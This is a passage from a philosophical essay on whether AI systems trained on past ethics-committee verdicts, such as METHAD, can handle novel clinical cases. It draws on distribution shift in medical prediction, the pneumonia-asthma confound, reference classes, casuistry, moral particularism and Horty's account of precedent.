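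Recording more cases on the same form would not help. Someone has to think of the missing question, add it to the form, and find the answer for the old cases. That may be impossible for cases taken from textbooks, since the textbook might not mention whether the patient was infectious.

The data can also lack an option. Suppose a family wants their father put on a ventilator and his doctors think it would be pointless. An experienced clinician might propose a three-day trial, with an agreed date to review it. If every label in the data is "treat" or "don't treat", a model fitted to those labels can't propose the trial. A system that scores each option by its features may still be able to assess a new one. For example, staff could enter a newly invented drug on METHAD's form, but they would have to think of that option themselves.

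New options can also make old verdicts obsolete. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* cites new treatments that change outcome rates as an example of an abrupt change in the relationship a model has learned. A committee may have been right to advise against aggressive care for a hopeless disease, but the same advice would be wrong once a cure existed.

### When the same description calls for a different verdict

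Concept shift can occur without any change in the patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* gives the example of updated clinical guidelines, which lead to different labels for the same features. Moving to another jurisdiction can have the same effect. Meier and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions a patient's right to consent to certain interventions does not depend on having reached the age of majority. To use METHAD there, its developers would have to remove the question about age.

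Adding more old cases only strengthens the outdated pattern. The developers need new labels, and they can get some quickly by asking what the verdict on each old case would be now. It is hard to tell when new labels are needed, because the patients look the same as before and a program that monitors only their features will not detect the change. A model that predicts deaths receives the true outcomes within weeks or months, but a moral machine receives new labels only if a committee keeps judging cases without it.

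When moral opinion changes, it is less clear that the right verdict has changed. It has changed if the system is meant to predict what a committee would decide. But if the system is meant to predict what staff ought to do, the earlier committees may have been mistaken, in which case the labels were wrong from the start.

### The pneumonia model that counted asthma as protection

Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known example of a pattern that depended on past practice. A project in the mid-1990s aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. One program in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment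 was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

The observed risk mixes the patient's condition with the care that staff chose:

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, home) × P(home | asthma)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die if they go to intensive care and 20 percent die at home, and that staff send 95 percent of them to intensive care. The observed death rate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.75 percent, about half the 10.9 percent for all patients in the dataset. If a hospital read this as low risk and sent asthmatic patients home, their death rate would rise towards 20 percent. Caruana (2022), in the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls such a model correct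 for a health insurer, which only needs to know how many patients will die under present care. The gap appears when a hospital uses the prediction to change that care.

A test set would not have revealed the error, because the held-back patients had received the same care. A program that had failed to learn the asthma rule would have scored worse on that test set. Data from more patients at the same hospitals would also have supported the rule. Caruana and colleagues point out that collecting unbiased data would usually be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold or randomise care. Physicians caught the problem because they could read the rule and saw that it contradicted what they knew.

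The project also had neural networks, which were more accurate (an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset), but the team chose not to use them on patients. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody could see, for example among pregnant women. The later model by Caruana and colleagues learned the asthma pattern again, but its users can delete or redraw the asthma curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk that this model predicted, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause.

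Warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can show a related dependence on doctors' judgment. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning program. Its AUROC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when evaluators left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Much of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore have come from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Yang and colleagues caution that leaving out predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the drop doesn't measure the doctors' contribution exactly. The problem isn't inevitable, since a similar restriction barely affected an updated version, whose AUROC went from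 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

All these models predict illness or death, but the same thing can happen with moral verdicts. Suppose a hospital's palliative team visits each dying patient daily, and a committee there regularly approves stopping antibiotics for these patients. A program trained on those verdicts would give the same advice at a hospital with no such team. Faulty medical predictions can also affect moral advice directly, because staff enter how likely a treatment is to help on METHAD's form.

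### COVID-19 triage

A new situation can have several gaps at once. In the spring of 2020, an intensive care unit might have had one free ventilator and two patients who needed it, both lucid and both wanting treatment. METHAD assesses each patient separately, so it would presumably recommend the ventilator for both. The second patient is a missing feature. The disease is also outside the data, and staff who had to enter the likelihood of a benefit would have been guessing. Older survival figures for ventilated patients came from units with normal staffing, which an overcrowded unit could not match. Doctors also had to consider taking a ventilator from a patient who still wanted it and giving it to someone with a better chance, an option that committees rarely face in ordinary times.

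The right verdict for a given description may also have changed. A frail patient who would have got the bed in January might not have got it in April under a crisis guideline. These guidelines differed between countries, so labels from one country would have been an unreliable guide in another.

Averages can easily hide such a change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When they compared the whole pandemic with the period before it, they found no shift. With a rolling fourteen-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. They got the best results by retraining the model on the previous sixty days of data, a period that allowed for delays in recording deaths. A hospital with no earlier data would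 therefore have waited through much of the first wave before it could retrain this way. They report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged model. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, so the reported gain needs confirmation.

A pandemic is hard to overlook, and staff knew that ordinary rules no longer applied. A defender of moral machines could therefore argue, with some force, that triage is an unfair example because no sensible doctor would have consulted METHAD about it. Staff have much less warning when a single infectious patient arrives on an ordinary day.

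### How much accuracy medical models lose

In recent studies of medical prediction, losses in performance vary widely. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a sepsis model trained on American intensive-care data to 40,132 admissions in Berlin, and its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Part of the fall may be due to the labels, because the Berlin data had no laboratory cultures and the researchers had to infer infection from antibiotic treatment.

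*A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 91 studies. The median AUROC was 0.886 for predictions six hours before the onset of sepsis, and 0.783 when researchers tested models at other hospitals over the patient's whole stay. These two figures differ in the prediction task as well as the hospitals. The median utility score, which measures how useful the alarms are, fell from 0.381 to −0.164 at outside hospitals.

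Other models lose little or nothing. *Saga* (2026) describes a system for cancer patients whose three main scores fell by only 0.026 to 0.030 at other medical centres. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.870 on its own test set and about 0.89 on patients from later years. An older review of 86 radiology algorithms, cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, found intermediate losses. On outside data, 81 percent of the algorithms lost accuracy, but only about a quarter lost 0.1 or more.

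The size of the gap between new cases and past ones is a poor guide to how much predictions will worsen. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour-detection model on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference hospitals. On one measure of distance, the first hospital's images were about 130 times as far from the reference images as ordinary variation would explain, and the second's were about 270 times as far. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose slightly at the second.

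It also isn't obvious beforehand which changes will do harm. When two Toronto hospitals replaced a blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive version, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift. At another hospital, a change in the number of tests for a different heart marker lowered the AUROC of their model by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The model transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals but not the other way round.

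These figures make it unsafe to assume either that a case-based system will fail in a new setting or that a good test score will carry over to it, though none of them measures moral advice.

### Why an overall score can hide the problem

Suppose a moral machine errs on 5 percent of familiar cases and 40 percent of new ones, and that 2 percent of cases are new. Its total error is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 4.9% + 0.8% = 5.7%

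The new cases raise the total error by only 0.7 percentage points. In a test of 200 cases, the hospital would expect about eleven mistakes instead of ten, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only four of the 200 cases would be new, too few to measure the 40 percent error rate on new cases. If the share of new cases rose to 20 percent, as it might in a pandemic, the total error would rise to 12 percent and the hospital would probably notice.

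*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the same warning about medical models, whose average performance can hide a decline in particular groups of patients. Reporting results by group helps when someone has already identified the group. Results are easy to break down by age and sex, but the records don't identify patients whose situation is new.

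### When a gap matters

A gap does harm when three conditions hold together. First, the difference must change the right verdict. The more sensitive blood test in Toronto was a real change but required no response, and the arrival of the first left-handed beekeeper doesn't require one either.

The second condition is that the system does not register the difference. It could register a gap in either of two ways. Its description of the case could include the relevant fact and its pattern could still give the right answer, as happened with the additive pneumonia model for thousands of unseen profiles, or it could detect that the case lies outside its data and refer it to a person. The system has some chance of detecting rare situations and out-of-range values. It has very little chance of detecting missing features and patterns due to past practice, because the patient looks ordinary and the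 test score looks good.

The third condition is that the error does serious harm. If the machine wrongly recommends waiting a day before starting a drip, and staff review the patient the next morning, the delay may do little harm. A transfusion forced on a Jehovah's Witness cannot be undone, and neither can the withdrawal of a ventilator from someone who would have recovered. The same error rate on new cases might therefore be acceptable for some kinds of decision but not others.

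Premise 2 requires only the first condition, which the cases of the infectious woman, the changed consent law and the two patients with one ventilator all meet. The premise is true, but it does not specify how often such situations arise. The 2 percent in the calculation is invented, and studies of sepsis and tumours cannot show the real rate among disputes that reach an ethics committee.

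## Why past cases may not settle a new one

The simple formula for the hypothetical hospital, "override when harm exceeds capacity by 3 or more", matches the committee's verdict in all eight past cases. A different formula, "override when harm is at least 1.7 times capacity", also matches all eight. Harm was at most 1.5 times capacity when the committee respected a patient's refusal (case H), and at least 1.8 times capacity when it overrode one (case F).

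Suppose a deeply confused woman pushes away a nurse who is trying to dress a shallow wound on her leg. Staff score her capacity at 1 and the harm at 3. The harm exceeds her capacity by only 2, so the first formula gives "respect", but it is three times her capacity, so the second gives "override". Each formula has an advantage. The first never permits force to prevent a trivial harm, however confused the patient is, while the second protects patients who have almost no capacity even from small harms.

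Both formulas reproduce the eight verdicts perfectly, so the verdicts give no reason to choose one over the other. The choice has to rest on something else, such as an ethicist's view about the use of force or merely the programmer's habit of subtracting rather than dividing. Larger systems have the same problem. Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* that a model can usually learn from the same data in many equally good ways, and that the learning algorithm does not identify a single best one. If the committee decided the confused woman's case, the hospital could discard one of the two formulas, but many others would still fit.

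More cases of the old kind would not help the hospital decide about the lucid woman whose infection threatens the ward. Suppose the hospital adds a score for danger to others and changes its rule to "override when harm − capacity + k × danger is at least 3". Every past patient scores 0 for danger, so every value of k fits the eight cases equally well. The woman has a capacity of 9, a harm of 6 and, say, a danger of 8, which makes her total −3 + 8k. The rule gives "override" if k is at least 0.75 and "respect" otherwise. A program that starts with k at zero and changes it only to improve the fit will leave it there, so it will answer "respect" because of the starting value.

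All prediction from experience has this difficulty, however. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, but it is also "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the evidence, yet nobody expects the emeralds examined after that date to be blue. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) observed that the intuitive reason is that green emeralds resemble one another more than grue ones would, but he thought the general notion of similarity had dubious scientific standing. The pneumonia model predicted deaths well even though several rules fit its cases too. Critics of moral machines therefore need a further reason to think that similarity, or whatever else determines the choice between rules, is less reliable in ethics.

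### Similar in which respects?

Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that calling two things similar conveys very little information until one specifies in which respects. In his example, a spectator at an airport might group the luggage by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about who owns it and where it is going. No single grouping is correct for every purpose.

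Someone has to decide how much each respect counts, as well as which respects to compare. On the hospital's two scores, the past case nearest to the confused woman is D, which is about 2.2 units away and labeled "respect". Case E is 3 units away and labeled "override". If the programmer decides that differences in capacity should count double, the distance to D rises to 4.1 and the distance to E stays at 3. E is then the nearest case, so the verdict changes from "respect" to "override", although nothing about any patient has changed.

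Later researchers made similarity more precise. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a measure that adds up the features two things share and subtracts those that only one of them has, weighting each set. But *Similarity* (2010), a post about biological classification on the blog Evolving Thoughts, points out that such a measure reflects only the features people choose to put into it. The post describes how biologists once hoped that computers would sort organisms into groups without any theory. Different choices of components produced different groups, and the cut-offs were conventions. Bacteriologists tended to require 70 percent similarity, while other biologists required 90 percent or more.

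Data can help choose the weights. If patients with the same capacity usually received the same verdict, while patients with the same harm often did not, a program could learn that capacity matters more than harm. It cannot learn the weight of a feature that never varied in the data, such as danger to others.

### The reference class problem

Doctors face a version of this choice when they estimate a patient's chances. In an invented example, an 82-year-old man who still cycles every day is in intensive care with pneumonia. Of 400 earlier patients over 80, 45 percent died. Of 300 earlier patients with no other illness, 15 percent died. He belongs to both groups. Narrowing the comparison to patients who also belonged to both gives a closer match but leaves only four cases. One of those four died, which is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1 to 80 percent.

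Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious when probability is defined as a frequency, since a frequency is always measured within some group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival accounts of probability face it too. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that doctors cannot avoid it by treating a probability as their own degree of belief, because they must still choose which objective considerations to base that belief on.

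Beil and colleagues describe this problem in intensive care. Doctors there often compare a patient's most salient traits with those of earlier patients who had the same main disorder. This works unevenly because many patients have several processes going on at once. Machine learning can take more traits into account, and Beil and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.78 or less for conventional scores. Data can also reveal better groups. Seymour and colleagues, whom they cite, divided sepsis into four previously unrecognised types with different death rates.

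Improvements of this kind make predictions better across many patients. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual. Beil and colleagues go further and claim that for a single patient there is no objective difference between a predicted mortality of 10 percent and one of 90 percent. That seems too strong, because a family deciding about one patient has good reason to treat the two forecasts differently if the model's forecasts have usually matched the death rates. Beil and colleagues are more persuasive when they suggest that doctors can observe the patient for a while and use the course of the illness to reduce the uncertainty.

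Predicting a moral verdict also requires choosing a reference class. The lucid woman with the infection is a competent patient refusing treatment, and staff nearly always respect such refusals. She is also someone who could infect others, and health authorities sometimes isolate such people against their will. In moral cases, the choice of class is much harder to separate from the moral question, because anyone who picks a class has largely decided which consideration should prevail.

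### A formula for learning from similar cases

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed a general formula for decisions of this kind, which they call case-based decision theory. The decision-maker remembers past problems, what someone did about each, and how it turned out. The value of an act a for the present problem is then

U(a) = s(p, q₁)u(r₁) + … + s(p, qₙ)u(rₙ)

The sum covers only the past cases in which someone chose act a. The present problem is p, the past problems are q₁ to qₙ, s is how similar each one is to p, and u(r) is how good the result was. The decision-maker chooses the act with the highest value.

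Suppose a patient has an infected foot, and the hospital has records of two similar patients who received an antibiotic drip. The first has a similarity of 0.8 and had a good result, worth 5. The second has a similarity of 0.5 and had a bad result, worth −4. The value of the drip is 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2. With a third patient, whose similarity is 0.6, staff waited, and the result was worth 1, so the value of waiting is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. None of the recorded patients had an amputation, so its value is 0, and the formula favours the drip.

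If no past case is at all similar to the new one, every s is 0 and every act has a value of 0. The formula then returns a tie, which is reasonable when experience offers no guidance. But this requires similarities of exactly zero, and many common measures of similarity shrink with distance without ever reaching zero. If every similarity were a thousand times smaller than in the example, the drip would have a value of 0.002 and waiting 0.0006, so the drip would still rank first. A program that uses such a measure and reports only the top-ranked act will therefore give the same advice whether the past cases closely match the present one or barely resemble it.

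An untried act can also rank first for a poor reason. If the drip and waiting had both turned out badly, their values would be negative, and amputation would rank first because its value, as an untried act, is 0. In the theory, zero is the aspiration level, the result that the decision-maker regards as good enough. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) explains that a decision-maker with some acts that reach this level will choose among them rather than try others. Choosing this way may be sensible for someone picking a restaurant, but a hospital would want a better reason to amputate than the bad results of the other treatments in its records.

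The theory can extend experience from one act to another. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Act Similarity in CBDT* gives the example of driving on the left in New York, which may resemble driving on the right in London. Results from other operations could then count towards the value of amputation, but someone would still have to supply the similarities. In the working paper *Case-Based Decision Theory*, both the similarities and the utilities can come from the decision-maker's preferences, so the cases do not determine how similar they are.

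Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote about decisions under uncertainty, where the results of past acts are known. Ethics committees often lack such results, because nobody can observe afterwards whether overriding a refusal was right.

### Settled cases and the differences between them

In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry, an older method of moral reasoning that starts with cases on which nearly everyone agrees and moves to less clear ones. A clinician might start with a lucid adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion, then ask whether the verdict should change if the Witness is pregnant, is under pressure from a relative, or is refusing on behalf of their child.

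Casuists give past cases a central place, but a settled case does not determine which of its differences from a new case matter, so the casuist has to judge each one. A program could imitate such judgments if people had labelled enough pairs of cases that differ in just one respect, as the METHAD team did with its variations. It would have learned only about those differences. When a new patient differs in some other respect, the casuist has to make a further judgment, and the program needs an assumption about how that difference affects the verdict.

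### Whether a reason always counts the same way

Moral particularists doubt that any such assumption is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that Aristotle was a forefather of the view, because he held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part". Its best-known modern defender, Jonathan Dancy, holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. For example, the fact that a treatment will prolong life is usually a reason to give it, but may be a reason not to if the patient is in constant pain that nobody can relieve.

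Generalists reply that properly stated moral principles stay constant. In this example, the reason to treat might be that treatment gives the patient more life worth having, which always counts in its favour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses a similar reply, that if killing an attacker is permissible, the true principle may be that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Particularists answer that the features of the case determine the verdict, even when a principle gives the same one. Generalists also have to avoid making their principles trivial. As *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* notes, "murder is always wrong" would be true but uninformative if "murder" meant wrongful killing.

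The philosopher Marcello Guarini defends a position in between. A total standard, such as "killing is wrong" without exceptions, settles every case it covers. A contributory standard holds only that killing counts against an act, and other considerations may outweigh it. The strong version gives each consideration a fixed weight, while the weak version, which Guarini prefers, fixes only whether it counts for or against an act and lets other facts change how much. For example, planning a killing in advance may make it worse if the killer is a bank robber, but careful planning in a just war may make the killing less bad by keeping it under control.

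These positions differ in how much a program must learn from past cases. If the weights are fixed, a weighted sum is enough, and twenty yes-or-no features require learning only 21 numbers. If any feature can change the effect of any other, the program must also learn a weight for each pair of features, which adds 190. If the effect can depend on every combination of features, as an extreme particularist would allow, the number of weights rises to more than a million. Past cases then give no information about an unseen combination unless the program assumes that most of those weights are small or follow a pattern. On Guarini's weak version, past cases can show which side a feature supports, but they may not show how much it counts in a new combination.

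Particularism does not rule out machine learning altogether. Dancy himself suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. But according to an abstract for a talk at IPM, a research institute in Tehran, neural networks would fail as well as hand-written rules if the more radical versions of particularism were true. A clinician's twenty years of experience would also be much less useful, since what she learned from one patient might not apply to the next.

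### Guarini's experiments with Jack and Jill

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small neural network called the Moral Case Classifier. Each case describes Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, and includes a motive and a consequence. The network receives the description one phrase at a time and learns to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

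Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A kidnapped person wakes up connected to a violinist, who will die unless he can use her kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought the captive may disconnect herself, and argued by analogy that abortion after rape is also permissible. Guarini labelled cases as permissible when Jack or Jill let someone die to escape an imposed burden, but as impermissible when they killed for that reason. With four cases of each kind in its training set, the network classed all 33 new cases of letting die as permissible and all 33 new cases of killing as impermissible.

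Guarini then looked at how the network had arranged the cases internally. It has 24 hidden units between input and output, so each case corresponds to a point in a 24-dimensional space. The arrangement developed as the network learned to classify the cases, without any information about which ones were similar. Guarini measured distances in a way that accounts for how widely each group of cases is spread. By that measure, one case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible.

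He explains this by supposing that killing counted against the act and escape from a burden counted in its favour throughout the network. On his account, escape outweighed killing in the hidden units, but killing outweighed escape at the output. A strict holist, who thinks that the two features contribute only as an indivisible whole, has trouble explaining why the case was so close to the permissible ones. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises a related doubt about whether Dancy's particularism can explain how similarity between cases comes in degrees.

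The experiment shows that a network can combine familiar moral features in new ways after training on few examples. It is weaker evidence about how moral reasons work, since Guarini chose both the features and the labels, and he accepts that another measure of distance might give different results. Every consideration in the test cases also appeared in the training cases. The experiment also does not answer Thomson's question, because someone persuaded by her analogy would relabel the cases of killing, and a network trained on the new labels might fit them just as well. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, adds that the network cannot by itself represent or offer reasons.

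### When a precedent binds

Lawyers have asked for centuries when an old decision settles a new case. The philosopher John Horty gave an exact answer in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* and other work. He describes a case by its factors, each of which favours one side. In what he calls the result model, a precedent binds a new case that is at least as strong for the side that won. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) states this as two conditions. The new case must have every factor that favoured the winning side in the precedent, and it must have no factor favouring the losing side that the precedent lacked.

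Suppose a lucid patient with a long-held religious objection to blood transfusions refused one, and a committee respected the refusal even though the patient was likely to die. The table shows how the two conditions apply to four later patients.

| Later patient | Factors for respecting the refusal | Factors for overriding it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lucid, long-held objection, written directive | death likely | bound: respect |
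| 2 | lucid, long-held objection | none | bound: respect |
| 3 | lucid, long-held objection | death likely, danger to others | open |
| 4 | lucid | death likely | open |

The precedent settles the first two cases because the argument for respecting the refusal is at least as strong as before. For patient 3, the committee may decide either way without contradicting its earlier verdict, because nobody has yet weighed danger to others against a lucid refusal. Patient 4 lacks the long-held objection that may have convinced the committee in the earlier case.

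Precedents can also contradict each other. If another committee had overridden the refusal of someone exactly like patient 1, the two decisions would require opposite verdicts on the next such patient. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an abstract example in which one precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff and another forces a decision for the defendant. Lawyers can often resolve such a conflict by checking which court made each decision and when, but hospital ethics committees usually have no comparable way to rank decisions.

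A precedent can apply to more cases if the committee stated its reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that in Horty's reason model, the judge picks out the factors that are sufficient for the decision despite all the opposing factors. If the committee gave lucidity alone as its reason, it ranked lucidity above the likelihood of death, so it must also respect patient 4's refusal. Over time, such decisions build up a ranking of reasons. An artificial agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) learns such priorities from a judge's feedback on particular cases. Patient 3's case is still open, because the committee has never ranked lucidity against danger to others.

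The same test works with scores if everyone agrees that less capacity and more harm both favour overriding a refusal. With the eight cases at the hypothetical hospital, it settles 80 of the 121 possible pairs of whole-number scores from 0 to 10. The other 41 include the pair for the confused woman with the leg wound. They also include the feverish, muddled man's scores of 2 and 7, even though nearest-neighbour lookup and both formulas give "override" for him. Case C involved slightly more harm than his case, and case E slightly less capacity, so neither settles it.

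The share of new cases that precedents settle can fall quickly as the number of features grows. If each case had twenty yes-or-no features, all as random as coin tosses, the chance that a new case is at least as strong as a given precedent on every feature would be (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Sixty-nine precedents would then settle at most 22 percent of new cases. Among real patients, common combinations of features recur, so the true share could be much higher.

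Horty's test also depends on a description that includes every relevant factor. If only her two scores count, the case of the lucid woman with the infection is settled. She has more capacity than the patient in case B and faces less harm, so the committee's verdict on B binds it to respect her refusal. Once staff add danger to others as a factor, the case becomes open. If nobody had recorded that factor, the test would make the hospital wrongly confident that the case was settled. The test also assumes that adding a factor to one side never weakens that side's argument, which a particularist would dispute.

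### From easy cases to Charlie Gard

Charlie Gard was a British baby with a rare inherited disease. In 2017 his parents wanted to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment, but his doctors in London thought life support should stop. The courts agreed with the doctors. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) uses his case to question whether METHAD could help committees with the disputes where they most need it.

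Demaree-Cotton and colleagues note that METHAD's training cases involve rather obvious decisions that committees could agree on. It is fairly clear that an unconscious adult should have a painful emergency operation that will probably save her life, but much less clear whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. The patterns that indicate lung cancer probably extend to new patients, but Demaree-Cotton and colleagues see less reason to expect that the right trade-offs in easy moral cases also apply in hard ones.

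Even if the same trade-off does apply, we may not be able to work it out from easy cases. Suppose a treatment is right when the chance of success times the years of good life gained exceeds r times the years of pain, where r is how heavily pain counts. (The figures here are invented.) An operation with a 90 percent chance of 40 more years and about two weeks of pain is clearly right, which shows only that r is below 900. Six months of pain for a 1 percent chance of one more month is clearly wrong, which shows only that r is above 0.0017. Now consider a child with a 1 percent chance of 50 good years after three months of pain. Treatment is right only if r is below 2, and a thousand more cases as easy as the first two might not settle whether it is.

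A committee's agreement also affects which cases get into the data. If developers keep only cases with a settled verdict, they remove many of the cases that would narrow the range of r. Casebooks may have the same bias, since writers often choose clear examples to illustrate a principle.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues consider the reply that hard cases may have no single right answer. A program could then show that one set of weights supports ending treatment and another supports continuing it. This would help committee members see why they disagree, but the program would no longer be giving a verdict.

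Their own proposal is to train a program on very many ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases. They answer Meier and colleagues' objection that surveys leave out too much detail by arguing that the simple cases need only teach the program how people respond to considerations such as intention, harm, autonomy and fairness. The program could then apply those lessons to long and complicated cases. They think it might even have an advantage over people in such cases, because people have limited attention and their intuitions shift with whichever aspect of a case they are considering. They would first want to check that the survey answers do not depend on irrelevant details such as wording, and they do not want the program to replace committees.

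Surveys would remedy some of the problems with casebooks, because researchers could write cases with any combination of features. Including cases where the considerations are closely balanced would narrow the range of r. But the proposal still assumes that considerations work in a complicated case much as they do in simple ones. Guarini's weak standards, on which only the direction in which a consideration counts is constant, would not justify that assumption, and Demaree-Cotton and colleagues present no experiment that tests it. The program would also learn the public's opinions rather than a committee's.

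### When past cases do fix the answer

Past cases settle a new case most securely when the new case is at least as strong as a precedent on every consideration that matters. Nobody then needs to know the exact weights. This can happen even when the new case has an unprecedented feature. Suppose a patient has a capacity of 1, the harm is 8, and he is also infectious. Cases C and E already support overriding his refusal, and the danger to others strengthens the argument. So premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because a situation can be new in a morally relevant respect and still have a settled answer. But people supplied the judgment that danger to others counts in favour of overriding a refusal, since the past cases did not establish it.

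Requiring this much for every case would be too strict, since it would leave even the feverish man's case open. A more practical test is whether all the rules that fit the past cases, and that informed people would take seriously, agree about the new one. For the feverish man they probably do, because a rule that respected his refusal would have to give great weight to a single point of harm or capacity, which few people could defend. Two sensible rules disagree about the confused woman with the leg wound, though a few verdicts on similar patients might settle her case. No number of verdicts on patients who endangered nobody can settle the infectious woman's case. For a child like Charlie Gard, the useful verdicts would be on closely balanced cases, where committees are least likely to agree.

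Premise 3 is therefore true of only some new situations. Where it is true, the past cases do not settle the question for a clinician who relies on them alone either. The premise can count in the clinician's favour only if she has something besides those cases to rely on.

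## What judging a case involves that predicting a verdict does not

According to Premise 4, clinicians reason about the case itself, which can involve several activities. Suppose a doctor has a form that lists a capacity of 9 and a harm of 6 for the lucid woman with the spreading infection, and goes to talk to her about her refusal.

At the bedside, the doctor notices that the patient in the next bed is having chemotherapy, which weakens resistance to infection. The form had no question about neighbours. She rings the laboratory to find out how easily the strain spreads. She asks the woman why she is refusing, and learns that a drip once gave her a frightening reaction. The doctor suggests tablets, which nobody had proposed. The woman refuses those as well, so the doctor weighs her right to refuse against the danger to the neighbour. She decides to move the woman to a single room against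 her will, and explains why. A nurse objects that they could move the neighbour instead, and the doctor changes her mind.

The doctor added facts to the description x when she noticed the neighbour, rang the laboratory and questioned the woman. She added an option to the possible verdicts y when she suggested tablets. Case-based prediction has a counterpart only to the weighing, which starts once both x and y are complete. A label also leaves out her explanation and her change of mind, which came after the first verdict.

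Much of what the doctor contributed required no difficult moral reasoning. If the woman had accepted the tablets, nobody would have had to weigh anything. A hospital could therefore have doctors gather the facts and a program weigh them. METHAD works roughly this way, since staff fill in its form. To show that this division of labour is a mistake, critics need the narrower claim that clinicians also weigh the facts better than a program given the same facts.

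### Asking questions

A program can seek more information if someone has listed the question in advance. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the woman's strain spreads easily. Leaving her on the ward scores 0. Isolating her scores 10 if the strain spreads easily and −4 if it does not, because she would lose her freedom for nothing. Without a laboratory test, isolation has an expected score of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−4) = 0.2. With a test, staff would isolate her only if the strain spreads easily, so the expected score is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. The test therefore adds 2.8, and the program should request it unless the cost or delay outweighs that gain.

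The calculation cannot account for a question that nobody has listed, such as who is in the next bed. The questions worth asking also depend on the patient. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of a treatment that may make the fingers or limbs swell, a risk that a pianist, a professional runner and a teacher would each see differently. A form could ask for the patient's occupation, but it would need other questions to identify an amateur pianist or a teacher who knits.

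Sometimes a patient has no preference until the doctor asks. The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala University points out on its blog that patients are often unclear about what they prefer, so their preferences need a chance to form during the conversation. A preference predictor could at best estimate what such a patient would come to prefer, and that may depend on how the doctor conducts the conversation. When the patient cannot talk, the alternative to a predictor is less reliable, because staff must ask relatives, who may be unsure of the patient's wishes or disagree about them.

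### A heart defect and a rare deletion

Alexander and Carlisle, in *Ethical Analysis of Normative Biases In Data-Driven Medicine*, describe the case of a 30-year-old woman in her first pregnancy. Scans showed that the fetus had a double outlet right ventricle, a defect in which both main arteries leave from the right side of the heart. In the thirtieth week, genetic screening raised a strong suspicion of a 6p microdeletion, the loss of a small piece of chromosome 6. Doctors had almost no data on this situation, only a handful of reports in the medical literature.

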